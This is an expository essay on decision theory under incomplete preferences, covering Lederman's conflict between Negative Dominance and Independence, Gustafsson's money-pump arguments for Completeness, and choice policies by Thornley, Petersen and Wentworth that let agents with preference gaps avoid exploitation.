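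1. By Unidimensional Expectations, a coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is exactly as good as (0, 0). So is a coin toss between gaining and losing four oranges.
2. By Independence and Transitivity, an equal mixture of these two tosses is also exactly as good as (0, 0). The mixture gives a 1/4 chance each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Pareto makes each new outcome at least as good as the old one, and Converse Pareto makes it strictly better. By Independence, the improved mixture is better than the original, so the consumer prefers it to (0, 0).
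4. Two outcomes of the improved mixture, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in apples. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of these two is exactly as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, and an even chance of them is exactly as good as (4, −2).
5. By Independence, the improved mixture is exactly as good as a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the consumer prefers this toss to (0, 0).
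6. By Converse Pareto, the consumer prefers neither outcome of the toss to (0, 0), so step 5 contradicts Negative Dominance.

Diminishing returns or risk aversion would not avoid the conflict. Lederman shows that two weaker premises can replace Unidimensional Expectations. The first is that if a ≻ b ≻ c and these outcomes differ only in one fruit, some lottery between a and c is exactly as good as b. The second is that every lottery over a single fruit is exactly as good as some amount of that fruit, and that this amount lies strictly between the lottery's best and worst outcomes if the consumer prefers some of its outcomes to others. Both premises concern only one fruit at a time, so they are compatible with gaps between apples and oranges.

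Converse Pareto looks like a weak point, because it implies that no number of apples makes up for one lost orange. Lederman considers consumers who accept some trades. One of them weakly prefers a trade if it doesn't lose value whether an apple counts as two oranges or as half an orange. Lederman claims that his construction works for any two such rates, but it doesn't work for these. For example, this consumer accepts four apples for two oranges, and no other numbers in the construction give two gaps at these rates.

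The conflict remains, though. The consumer has a gap between (0, 0) and both (5, −3) and (−3, 5), which average (1, 1). By repeatedly applying Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, we can replace any of these outcomes with an equally good lottery over (8, 8), (8, −8), (−8, 8) and (−8, −8). For (0, 0), each has probability 64/256. For a toss between (5, −3) and (−3, 5), the probabilities are 65/256, 79/256, 79/256 and 33/256. The toss therefore gives the worst outcome a lower probability than (0, 0) does and each of the other three a higher one, so the consumer must prefer the toss.

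Even without Independence, Unidimensional Expectations conflicts with Statewise Maximality. Suppose that in one gamble the consumer loses four apples on heads and gains four on tails, while in another she loses two oranges on heads and gains four on tails. On average, she gains nothing from the first and one orange from the second, so she should prefer the second. But under Converse Pareto, there is a gap between the gambles' outcomes on both heads and tails, so Statewise Maximality permits her to have no preference between the gambles. Lederman takes this as a reason to replace Statewise Maximality with Negative Dominance.

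### A theory without Independence

Anyone who keeps Negative Dominance needs another theory of how to rank lotteries. Lederman calls a lottery good if every two of its outcomes are comparable, and proposes this axiom:

- Good Expectations: the agent is indifferent between a good lottery and its average.

The toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is good, so the consumer prefers it to (0, 0). The toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) isn't good, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

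The theory also includes Stochastic Dominance, with a correction from Jeffrey Russell. Suppose one lottery gives (2, 2) with a probability slightly above 2/3 and (0, 0) otherwise, while another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). On the usual definition, the first dominates the second, even though it might give (0, 0), which is worse than every outcome of the second. On the corrected definition, lottery A dominates lottery B if we can pair up equal portions of their probability so that A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every pair and better in at least one. The sweetened gamble still dominates the plain one, since we can pair law⁺ with law and music⁺ with music.

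In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman proves that Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent, given Pareto and Converse Pareto. He takes the smallest reflexive and transitive relation that satisfies the other axioms and checks that it never violates Negative Dominance. The outcomes of a good lottery can be ranked from worst to best, and its average lies between the two. So if the agent prefers one good lottery to another because its average is better, the best outcome of the first must be better than the worst outcome of the second. Stochastic Dominance can't create a violation either, because it replaces outcomes only with others at least as good.

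The proof shows that the axioms are consistent, but they leave many lotteries unranked. The agent prefers the toss between law and music to a guaranteed career that scores 0.4 or less on both scales, provided the two scores are equal. If that shared score is 0.6 or more, the agent prefers the guaranteed career. Between 0.4 and 0.6, Negative Dominance requires the agent to leave the two options unranked, whereas under the multi-utility rule the toss is exactly as good as a guaranteed career that scores 0.5 on both scales.

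The theory is compatible with a form of Continuity and with Independence for lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable with one another. But it violates Independence at steps 2 and 5 of the proof. In step 2, each of the two tosses is exactly as good as (0, 0), but the four-way mixture of them is not. Rejecting either step would block the proof, and it is an open question whether the theory can be revised to keep step 2.

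Lederman does not know why Independence should fail here. In Allais's case, someone defending a violation of Independence can say that mixing changes how safe a lottery is, and that rationality permits people to care about safety. But the consumer in the apples and oranges cases is neutral about risk, and a defender of Negative Dominance has to claim that even this consumer must violate Independence.

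### Explaining a preference for the toss

Keeping Independence also calls for an explanation. Schoenfield accused those who reject Statewise Maximality of having an expected-value fetish. Lederman thinks this charge fails in opaque sweetening cases, where Stochastic Dominance is enough to justify the preference, but has some force here. An agent that prefers the toss to teaching, but prefers neither of the toss's prizes to teaching, seems to value a feature of the lottery as a whole.

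If apparent gaps are really cases of vagueness, as Broome thinks, there is a good answer. Let w be the weight on the first score. Law is then better than teaching if w is above 0.25, and music is better than teaching if w is below 0.75. For every w, at least one of these careers is better than teaching, and so is the toss, whose value is always 0.5. It is therefore determinate that the toss is better than teaching, although neither career is determinately better. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) also find it especially natural to reject Negative Dominance on this view. Someone who believes in real gaps can't use this explanation.

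Francis and Gustafsson offer an explanation that is compatible with real gaps. Their example is a job with a choice of compensation packages:

| Option | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Mystery, heads | $100,000 | 55 days |
| Mystery, tails | $200,000 | 5 days |

The mystery option averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the plain option is better on average in both pay and vacation, by $10,000 and five days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain option, even if they didn't prefer it to either mystery package on its own. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that Negative Dominance is false. They accuse defenders of both Negative Dominance and Statewise Maximality of an "overall-ranking fetish".

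The example does not prove this from premises a defender of Negative Dominance already accepts. Valuing money and vacation linearly supports Unidimensional Expectations, but the mystery packages differ in both pay and vacation. We need Expectationalism, or something like Independence, to infer a preference for the plain option from its better averages. Lederman would point out that a toss between $200,000 with 55 days and $100,000 with 5 days has the same averages as the mystery option. The dispute is about whether the pairing of pay and vacation can matter, and the example assumes that it doesn't.

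Still, Negative Dominance is a claim about what rationality requires, so one rational person who prefers the plain option is enough to refute it. Such a preference seems sensible, and the person could explain it by the pay and vacation on offer, without appealing to any liking for chance. The example is therefore good evidence against Negative Dominance as stated, but weaker evidence that everyone must prefer the plain option. Lederman notes that his proof also works with a more modest principle, that rationality permits having no preference in these cases. Someone could accept that preferring the plain option is rational and still use this principle against Independence.

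Francis and Gustafsson also give an example from population ethics. Suppose a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Outcomes A and B both have a higher quality of life than C, but A's population is much smaller than C's and B's is larger by the same amount, so neither is better than C. A fair coin toss between A and B has the same expected population as C and guarantees a higher quality of life, so Francis and Gustafsson judge it better than C. The certain gain in quality makes this case more persuasive, but it still depends on the assumption that the two differences in size cancel out.

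Tarsney and colleagues describe a conflict that depends on fairness to individuals instead of averages. With the careers, it goes like this:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ann law, Ben music | Ann music, Ben law |
| Same career | both law⁺ | both music |

For each person, the lotteries differ only in that the second gives a half chance of law⁺ where the first gives a half chance of law, so the second seems better for both. But if law and music are incomparable for each person, every outcome of the second lottery is plausibly incomparable with every outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for defenders of incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance, though this means giving up deferentialism. Lederman doubts that this response helps with a single agent's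 preferences, because pay and vacation, unlike Ann and Ben, have no interests to respect.

Requiring preferences to be complete would also avoid the conflict, which arises only when there are gaps. Lederman counts this as some evidence for Completeness, but not much. It is easy to say which of two bundles of one-dollar bills is worth more, even if there is no fact about which of two casino gambles is. Similarly, we may learn little about how outcomes compare from difficulties in ranking lotteries. And if the agent knows that neither law nor music is better for it, it is hard to see what reason we could give the agent to form a preference between them.

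## Money-pump arguments for Completeness

If gaps in an agent's preferences could lead it to lose something it values, it would have a reason to fill them. Defenders of Completeness use money pumps to argue that such a loss can happen even if the agent knows in advance which choices it will face. But when there is a gap between two options, the agent's preferences don't determine which one it should take, so the arguments depend on what else rationality requires of its choices.

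### Choosing from a single menu

One rule for such an agent is maximality, which permits it to choose any available option unless it strictly prefers another available option. If its preferences are transitive and the menu is finite, at least one option is always permitted. To find one, the agent can start with any option and keep switching to one it strictly prefers. Because its preferences are transitive, it never returns to an option it has left, so on a finite menu it must eventually stop.

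Cyclic preferences can leave an agent with nothing to choose under this rule. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays much more. Whichever post the academic takes, the academic prefers one of the others.

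A stricter rule allows an option only if it is best under at least one admissible utility function. Levi's rule and Hare's prospectism are examples. For the two-score agent, let the admissible functions be the weighted averages that give both scores some weight. The rule then allows only maximal options, but not all of them. When law, music and teaching are all available, it rules out teaching, because under every weighting either law or music has a higher average.

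The stricter rule guarantees that some consistent weighing of the agent's values supports each choice. It also implies, implausibly in Lederman's view, that teaching is permissible when the only alternative is law and when the only alternative is music, but not when both are available. Maximality avoids this result, because an option that is maximal against each alternative separately is maximal against all of them together.

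The difference hardly matters for the money pumps in this section, because their crucial choices are between two options separated by a gap. Each option is higher on one score, and is best under any average that puts enough weight on that score, so both rules allow either choice. Gustafsson prefers to say that when there is a gap, each choice is neither rationally permitted nor rationally prohibited. He adds that his arguments need only the claim that neither choice is rationally prohibited.

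### The basic pump

Suppose the agent has an offer from a law firm. Let law⁻ be a slightly worse version of the same job, with 0.01 less on both scores. It scores (0.59, 0.39), so there is still a gap between it and music. The agent faces two choices and knows about both from the start:

1. Keep law, or give it up for music.
2. If it has given up law, keep music, or exchange music for law⁻.

Neither exchange goes against the agent's preferences, since it doesn't prefer law to music or music to law⁻. But if it makes both, it ends up with a worse version of a job it could have kept. Gustafsson credits this pump to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

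An agent that was indifferent between law and music would avoid the pump, because it would prefer music to law⁻ and so refuse the second exchange. The pump works only if the gap survives a souring, as every mild gap does. Gustafsson notes that without this feature the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical effect. Relabelling all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would not make it easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that every gap survives some souring of at least one of the options, and treats the agent as indifferent between any other two options when it prefers neither.

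Looking ahead doesn't clearly protect the agent from the money pump. It could use backward induction, predicting its later choices and taking them into account in its earlier ones. But it might choose either option at the second choice, so it has no definite prediction to use. Giving up law doesn't seem irrational, because it might lead to music, which is no worse than law. Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that the first exchange must be permissible. Gustafsson replies that Peterson treats the exchange as if nothing came after it.

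Still, the agent can avoid ending up with law⁻ by keeping law at the first choice or music at the second. If it tossed a fair coin at each choice, it would end up with law⁻ one time in four. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. This one is non-forcing, because every step is rationally permissible but at least one is not required. He concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, since the exploiter may merely swap one career for another. He also mentions the worry that they might be blocked by a further requirement of rationality that doesn't conflict with the agent's preferences.

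### The precaution principle

To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson first argues that the agent must not make the first exchange. He calls the principle behind this Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Let x⁻ be a souring of x. The principle applies when:

- the agent prefers x to x⁻;
- it does not prefer y to x⁻;
- it must either take x now or move on to a choice between x⁻ and y;
- it knows all this in advance.

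In these circumstances, it must take x.

In the basic pump, x is law and y is music, so the agent must keep law, and the pump fails.

The principle is trivial for an agent with complete preferences. If such an agent doesn't prefer y to x⁻, then x⁻ is at least as good as y, and x is better than both, so moving on could only make things worse. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, y may be no worse than x. The principle then requires the agent to give up its chance of y because it might take x⁻ instead.

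Precaution doesn't help with a pump that Peter Hammond described in 1988. The agent first chooses between two menus, one containing law⁻ and music, the other containing law and music⁻, a soured version of music. From either menu, it may take the soured option even though the unsoured version was on the other menu. Both menus carry the same kind of risk, so the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other. But this pump is also non-forcing, as the agent may take law or music instead.

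### Four offers

Gustafsson uses the principle against the agent in his Precaution Money Pump. It adds an option, law⁻⁻, which is a souring of law⁻. The agent starts with law and receives up to four offers, and the sequence ends if it accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law⁻ (0.59, 0.39) | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | law⁻⁻ (0.58, 0.38) | goes on to offer 3 |
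| 3 | music (0.40, 0.60) | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | music⁻ (0.39, 0.59) | keeps law (0.60, 0.40) |

There is a gap between every version of law and every version of music. Working backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, the agent might take music⁻ or keep law, because there is a gap between them.
- At offer 3, it can take music or move on to a choice between music⁻ and law. With music as x and law as y, the precaution principle requires it to take music.
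- At offer 2, it knows that declining will lead to music. There is a gap between music and law⁻⁻, so it might accept or decline.
- At offer 1, it can take law⁻ or move on to what is in effect a choice between law⁻⁻ and music. With law⁻ as x and music as y, the principle requires it to take law⁻.

So the agent must accept the first offer, although it could have declined all four and kept law. Gustafsson says that if its preferential gaps also persist when the options differ by small amounts of money, we can add more rounds of the same kind before this one. The agent then pays a large sum at the start to avoid the whole series.

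A more general principle, precautionary backward induction, gives the same results. It forbids an option if choosing it could rationally lead to something worse than a possible result of the alternative, but not vice versa.

Backward induction often relies on a doubtful assumption, that an agent would still choose rationally, and expect to, after it had made an irrational choice. Gustafsson shows that his pump doesn't need it:

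1. Suppose the agent could reach offer 4 without choosing irrationally. The reasoning above would then apply at offers 3 and 4, and declining offer 3 would be irrational. But the agent has to decline offer 3 to reach offer 4, so this is a contradiction.
2. Suppose it could rationally reach offer 3 but go no further. It would take music there, and by the reasoning about offers 1 and 2 it would have been irrational to decline offer 1.
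3. Suppose it could rationally reach offer 2 but go no further. It would have to take law⁻⁻ there, which is worse than law⁻, so again it would have been irrational to decline offer 1.

The only possibility left is that the agent accepts offer 1.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't require an agent to have compared every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. The agent therefore needs only a procedure for ranking options, much as a calculator can compute sums it doesn't store.

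### What the precaution principle rests on

Someone who believes in gaps has little reason to accept the precaution principle as it stands. Gustafsson derives it from four others:

- The Irrationality of Single Sourings: if an agent that knows its decision problem passes up x and later chooses x⁻ over y, although it prefers x to x⁻, this sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality.
- Rational Decomposition: if an agent makes an irrational sequence of choices, and its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
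- Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Suppose, to reach a contradiction, that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, including the gaps in its preferences, and that it can rationally give up law in the basic pump. If it also exchanged music for law⁻, the sequence of choices would be irrational by the first principle, so one of the two choices would be irrational by the second. By the third principle, it can't be the last choice, because law is no longer available at that point and the agent has no preference between music and law⁻. So giving up law would be irrational. By the fourth principle, giving up law is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep music.

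The first principle is stronger than a ban on paying for what one already has. At offer 3, the agent holds law. If it turns down music and then accepts music⁻, it hasn't ended up with anything worse than what it started with, so a ban on exploitation alone wouldn't rule this out. This still looks like a mistake, since the agent could have had music, which is better than music⁻.

Gustafsson once rejected Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he held that the earlier choice is irrational if the agent chooses law⁻ at the end, but would have been permissible if the agent had kept music. His present view seems better as an account of how to decide, because an agent can take into account what it expects to do later but can't use facts it doesn't have about its future choices.

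Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings. The first, by the second score, puts music first, then law, then law⁻. The second, by the first score, puts law first, then law⁻, then music. The first ranking supports exchanging law for music, and the second supports exchanging music for law⁻. Neither supports making both exchanges, because both rank law above law⁻. So each choice seems acceptable, although the sequence is irrational.

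Gustafsson objects that this treats each choice in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent confidently but wrongly expects to keep music. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the sequence has no effect if it never requires the agent to choose differently at any point. If the rule does apply at the last choice and forbids taking law⁻, then that choice is irrational, and Rational Decomposition is true after all. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend heavily on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle used to show that the last choice is not irrational.

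The pump also requires gaps that remain when either option is soured, since it includes soured versions of both law and music. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains after some souring of one option, it must also remain after some souring of the other, because whatever makes the two hard to compare should work in both directions. The sourings need not be the same size. For example, the gap between law and teaching is wider in one direction than in the other.

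The assumption is open to doubt as a general claim about rationality. The demanding rule requires a lead on both scores, so it leaves a gap between music, at (0.4, 0.6), and the gamble, at (0.6, 0.6). The gap survives a small souring of the gamble, but any version of music that the agent strictly disprefers to music is lower on both scores, so the agent prefers the gamble to it. The gap is therefore sensitive only to sourings of music. This doesn't help the agent's defence, because the pump requires only the gap between law and music. Mild gaps have the required symmetry by definition.

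Gustafsson considers a different exception, in which someone can't compare existing with never having existed. There may be no soured version of never having existed. He sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision. An agent might also care only about indivisible goods, which have no slightly worse versions. For this case, he suggests replacing the small loss with a small chance of a loss, which means the agent is exploited only by chance.

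### Choosing well instead of avoiding the choice

The obvious objection to the precaution principle is that an agent need not avoid a choice in which it can choose well. After giving up law in the basic pump, the agent can keep music and lose nothing. Precautions make sense against risks outside the agent's control, but here the only danger is its own next choice, and it has no preference that would lead it to the worse result.

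Suppose you have offers of a job in law and a place at a music school, and no preference between them. You may take either. Then the law firm announces that anyone who goes to the music school can still have a job at the firm afterwards, at slightly lower pay. You don't prefer that lower-paid job to music, but the precaution principle now requires you to take the original law job. It is hard to believe that an extra offer you are free to turn down could make it irrational to choose music.

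The agent might even be certain that it would choose well, for example because it always settles gaps by keeping what it has. Gustafsson discusses agents with such tie-breaking rules and replies that none of the principles behind precaution refers to what the agent believes about its later choices, so they are just as plausible when it is certain. He suspects that the objection is appealing because of a related idea, that it would be irrational to break the rule when the time came. That idea would block the argument, but it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

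The reply is right about what the argument depends on, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to accept. An agent that is certain it will keep music must still refuse to give up law, even though it expects to end up with something no worse. This could just as well be evidence that the principles can't all be true. Without the precaution principle, the agent may decline the first of the four offers. It may still end up paying for nothing, but the pump is then no more forcing than Chang's.

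### Why cyclic preferences are easier to exploit

In the original story, the academic has cyclic preferences, and the dean charges $20 for each swap, from full professor to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. The academic ends up with the first contract again, having lost $60. This version fails against an agent with foresight, who would see the last swap coming and stop earlier. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present a pump that works against such an agent, without assuming that the agent stays rational after an irrational choice. They use decision problems in which each choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence.

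The pump of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* has three offers. The academic starts with the full professorship, and the first offer is to pay a fee to keep it and receive no further offers. If the academic declines, the dean offers the associate professorship, and if the academic declines that too, the assistant professorship. At the last offer, the academic would take the assistant professorship over the full one. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and the academic would take associate. The first is then a choice between associate and the full professorship minus the fee, and the academic pays if the fee is small.

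This argument doesn't need a precaution principle, because at every step the academic strictly prefers the result of one choice to the result of the other. The pump against gaps uses the same kind of backward reasoning and also relies on Decision-Tree Separability, but it needs the precaution principle or the assumptions behind it too. Not all of its recommended choices end the sequence, since the agent may decline offer 2 and go on to offer 3, so Gustafsson has to prove separately that the agent can't rationally get that far.

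The two agents also differ in what they must do to avoid the loss. To keep the full professorship for free, the academic has to refuse the assistant professorship at the end, despite preferring it. The agent with gaps can decline all four offers and end up with law without turning down anything it prefers to law, because law is better than law⁻ and law⁻⁻, and there is a gap between law and either version of music.

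This weakens the case for Decision-Tree Separability when preferences have gaps. In the basic pump, the agent could refuse law⁻ at the end because it has already turned down law, which it prefers to law⁻. Gustafsson regards this as the sunk-cost fallacy, since law is no longer available and only the remaining options should matter. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Decision-Tree Separability leaves no role for what the agent remembers. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when they would lead someone to choose an option they now like less. But the agent doesn't prefer law⁻ to music, so it can let its past choice decide between them without acting against its preferences.

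*There are no coherence theorems* points out that a theorem, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, needs no substantive assumptions. Money-pump arguments do need them, and these assumptions may be false. A false assumption in the argument for Completeness would also affect Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, because they rely on Completeness.

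## Choice policies that avoid dominated outcomes

In the basic money pump, an agent with preference gaps can avoid a loss without acting against its preferences. It can adopt a policy, meaning a standing rule for choices that its preferences leave open. The simplest policy is to keep what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative.

### Keeping what one has

Suppose the two-score agent follows this rule. If it holds law, it refuses music but accepts law⁺. If it holds music, it refuses law⁺. An observer who read a preference into each choice would conclude that the agent prefers law to music, music to law⁺, and law⁺ to law, which is a cycle. Yet no one can use the cycle to exploit the agent. It swaps only for something it strictly prefers, so by Transitivity it prefers what it ends up with to everything it held before.

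The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete, and that they need not harm an agent whose choices depend on what it held before. *Choices without preferences* (2025) builds on recent work in economics and applies a rational analysis of incomplete preferences to several supposed anomalies in people's behaviour. These include status quo maintenance and the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

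John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has suggested the same rule for agents with gaps. It protects them from the basic pump, but it can also make them miss a sure gain. Suppose the agent starts with law and knows that it will face these choices:

1. Keep law, or swap it for music.
2. If it has swapped, keep music, or swap it for law⁺.

The agent doesn't strictly prefer music to law, so it refuses the first swap and ends up with law. It could have had law⁺ by making both swaps.

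### Never going below what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different policy, under which the agent doesn't choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. In the basic pump, the agent may give up law for music, but it must then refuse law⁻.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which choices it will face, and it can use backward induction. Suppose it can either take x or move on to a choice between y and z. The proof is by contradiction:

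1. An agent with foresight moves on only if at least one of y and z is not worse than x.
2. Suppose the policy then required it to act against a preference. The policy would have to forbid y, because x ≻ y, and so require z, although y ≻ z.
3. By Transitivity, x ≻ z. Both y and z are then worse than x, which contradicts step 1.

The proof extends to larger menus. The agent can start with a remaining option that is not worse than anything it has turned down. If it prefers another remaining option, it can move to that one, and repeat this until it prefers no other remaining option. By Transitivity, the final option is also not worse than anything the agent has turned down, so the agent can choose it without violating either the policy or its preferences.

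The proof needs Transitivity. Without it, an agent could have x ≻ y ≻ z but a gap between x and z. After turning down x, the agent would have to choose z over y, although it prefers y. Foresight matters because without it, an agent might give up law in the hope of music and then find only law⁻ and law⁻⁻ on offer, both of which the policy forbids.

If every offer is a swap that the agent can refuse, it always has a choice that the policy permits, even without foresight. Suppose that what it holds is not worse than anything it has turned down. If it prefers the new offer, it can accept, and by Transitivity its new holding is not worse than anything it has turned down. If it doesn't prefer the offer, it can refuse, because what it holds is not worse than the offer.

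The agent needs foresight to get law⁺ in the two-swap example. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule for such cases, naming it after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. Under Thornley's rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it strictly prefers, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It therefore ends up with music or law⁺, never law.

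### Strong maximality and Petersen's dynamic rule

Sami Petersen has developed a formal rule along these lines, building on a rule for single choices by Richard Bradley. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that if rationality doesn't require Completeness, it doesn't require full Transitivity either. It requires only Suzumura consistency, the ban on cycles that include a strict preference. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only roughly:

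| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is worse at maths and level in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better at one subject. She doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because neither is clearly better at anything. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks that she may leave them unranked. (One could object that Bob and Carol look more like a pair with a gap between them than like equals.)

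If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality allows her to give it to Ann or Carol. Bradley finds this odd, because it allows Carol to win when Bob can't, although the teacher ranks them equally. His rule, strong maximality, first eliminates an option if the agent strictly prefers another to it. It then eliminates any option exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Bob is eliminated because the teacher prefers Ann to him, and Carol is then eliminated because she ranks equally with Bob. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, the rule always leaves at least one if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If they are also transitive, as the two-score agent's are, the rule is equivalent to maximality.

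Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, applies strong maximality to whole plans. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at a given point in a decision tree if and only if:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy earlier.

Gustafsson's four-offer pump, in which the agent starts with law, shows what the second condition adds.

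| Offer | Final outcomes still available | Strongly maximal now | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | law⁻, law⁻⁻, music, music⁻, law | music, law | music, law |
| 2 | law⁻⁻, music, music⁻, law | music, law | music, law |
| 3 | music, music⁻, law | music, law | music, law |
| 4 | music⁻, law | music⁻, law | law |

At the last offer, the agent has a preferential gap between music⁻ and law. But law was acceptable at the start, when music was available, and music⁻ was not, so the agent keeps law. Under Gustafsson's precaution principle, it would have had to accept law⁻ at the first offer. Under Petersen's rule, it ends up with law or music.

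The second condition only narrows down the plans that already meet the first, so the rule never requires a choice against the agent's preferences. Unlike Thornley's policy, the rule also gives an answer when the agent has mistakenly reached a choice between law⁻ and law⁻⁻. The agent may then take law⁻.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. An invulnerable agent is both, but every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so being opportunistic is enough. In decision trees without chance events, Suzumura consistency and strong maximality make an agent unexploitable, even if it never looks ahead. Petersen proves that his dynamic rule also makes the agent opportunistic. An agent following this rule can reach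 exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start.

When a tree includes chance events, a plan specifies what to do after each possible outcome of those events. The agent compares plans by their expected value under a set of utility functions, with a single set of probabilities. Petersen's first result for these trees covers an agent that picks a permissible plan and keeps re-evaluating its plans as it moves through the tree. The result assumes that the agent's preferences are stable and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The second assumption fails if, for instance, someone predicts the agent's later choice and decides what to put in a box based on that prediction.

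To cover such cases, Petersen uses backward induction. When several options are tied at some point, the agent solves the rest of the problem separately for each and then compares the solutions, a procedure he takes from Rabinowicz. Ordinary strong maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism under backward induction, because options are compared locally, and an option that is acceptable locally may not be acceptable in the whole tree. For example, law⁻ and music are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding law rules out law⁻ but not music. Petersen proves that the dynamic rule guarantees opportunism, even when the agent's plans affect the probabilities.

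### The size of the loss

An agent without such a policy can lose something, but in a single round of the basic pump the loss is small if the gap is narrow. When both of law's scores are soured equally, the gap between law and music remains only if the souring is smaller than 0.2, so the agent loses less than that. If law scored (0.51, 0.49) and music (0.49, 0.51), the limit would be 0.02.

But an exploiter can repeat the round. From law⁻ the agent might move to music⁻, from there to law⁻⁻, and so on, until one of its scores reaches zero. With a narrower gap, the exploiter needs more rounds to take the same amount, so a narrow gap protects an agent that will face only a few offers. Thornley's policy protects the agent however wide the gap is, because after giving up law the agent can't accept any worse version of law.

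The width of the gap doesn't limit the gains an agent can miss. An agent that swaps only for what it strictly prefers won't trade law for music, even if it could then trade music for the best possible outcome. The agent loses out because it doesn't look ahead, since a shortsighted agent with complete preferences that ranked law above music would lose just as much.

### Contracts between subagents

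In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can benefit from filling them. In their example, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They call this pattern strong incompleteness. They treat such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto any trade.

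Suppose one subagent scores careers by security and the other by creative freedom. The agent is equally likely to start with law or with music. If it starts with law, it can swap to music, and if it starts with music, it can swap to law⁺. The security subagent would veto the first swap, and the freedom subagent would veto the second. But before the subagents know which career the agent will start with, they could agree to allow both swaps.

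| Start | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Law | law | music |
| Music | music | law⁺ |
| Average scores | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.505, 0.505) |

The chance of ending up with music is still 1/2, and law⁺ has replaced law. Both subagents gain on average, so both should sign the contract. The agent then acts as if it ranked law⁺ above music and music above law, which is a complete ranking. If one offer were twice as likely as the other, the contract could still keep the chance of music fixed by having the agent accept the likelier offer only half the time.

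Thornley replies that the veto rule is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, and a shortsighted one. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule instead. If an agent can't look ahead, it won't notice that it has missed law⁺, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On his reading, the argument applies only when something with foresight, such as a designer, shapes an agent that has none.

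Even a designer may gain nothing by filling the gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent has to choose between law and music, and it is equally likely that choosing music would lead to an offer of law⁺ or that choosing law would lead to an offer of music⁺. If the agent can't look ahead and picks law with probability p, it misses a sure gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1−p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first possibility instead has a probability of 0.6, the designer can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always pick music. Reducing it further requires giving the agent foresight.

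Wentworth answers that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of real environments. Thornley responds that such an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. For example, choosing music might give the agent a 50% chance of being offered law⁺, which it would accept. Choosing music is then a fifty-fifty lottery between law⁺ and music. This lottery scores (0.505, 0.505), so there is a gap between it and law, and neither choice is dominated.

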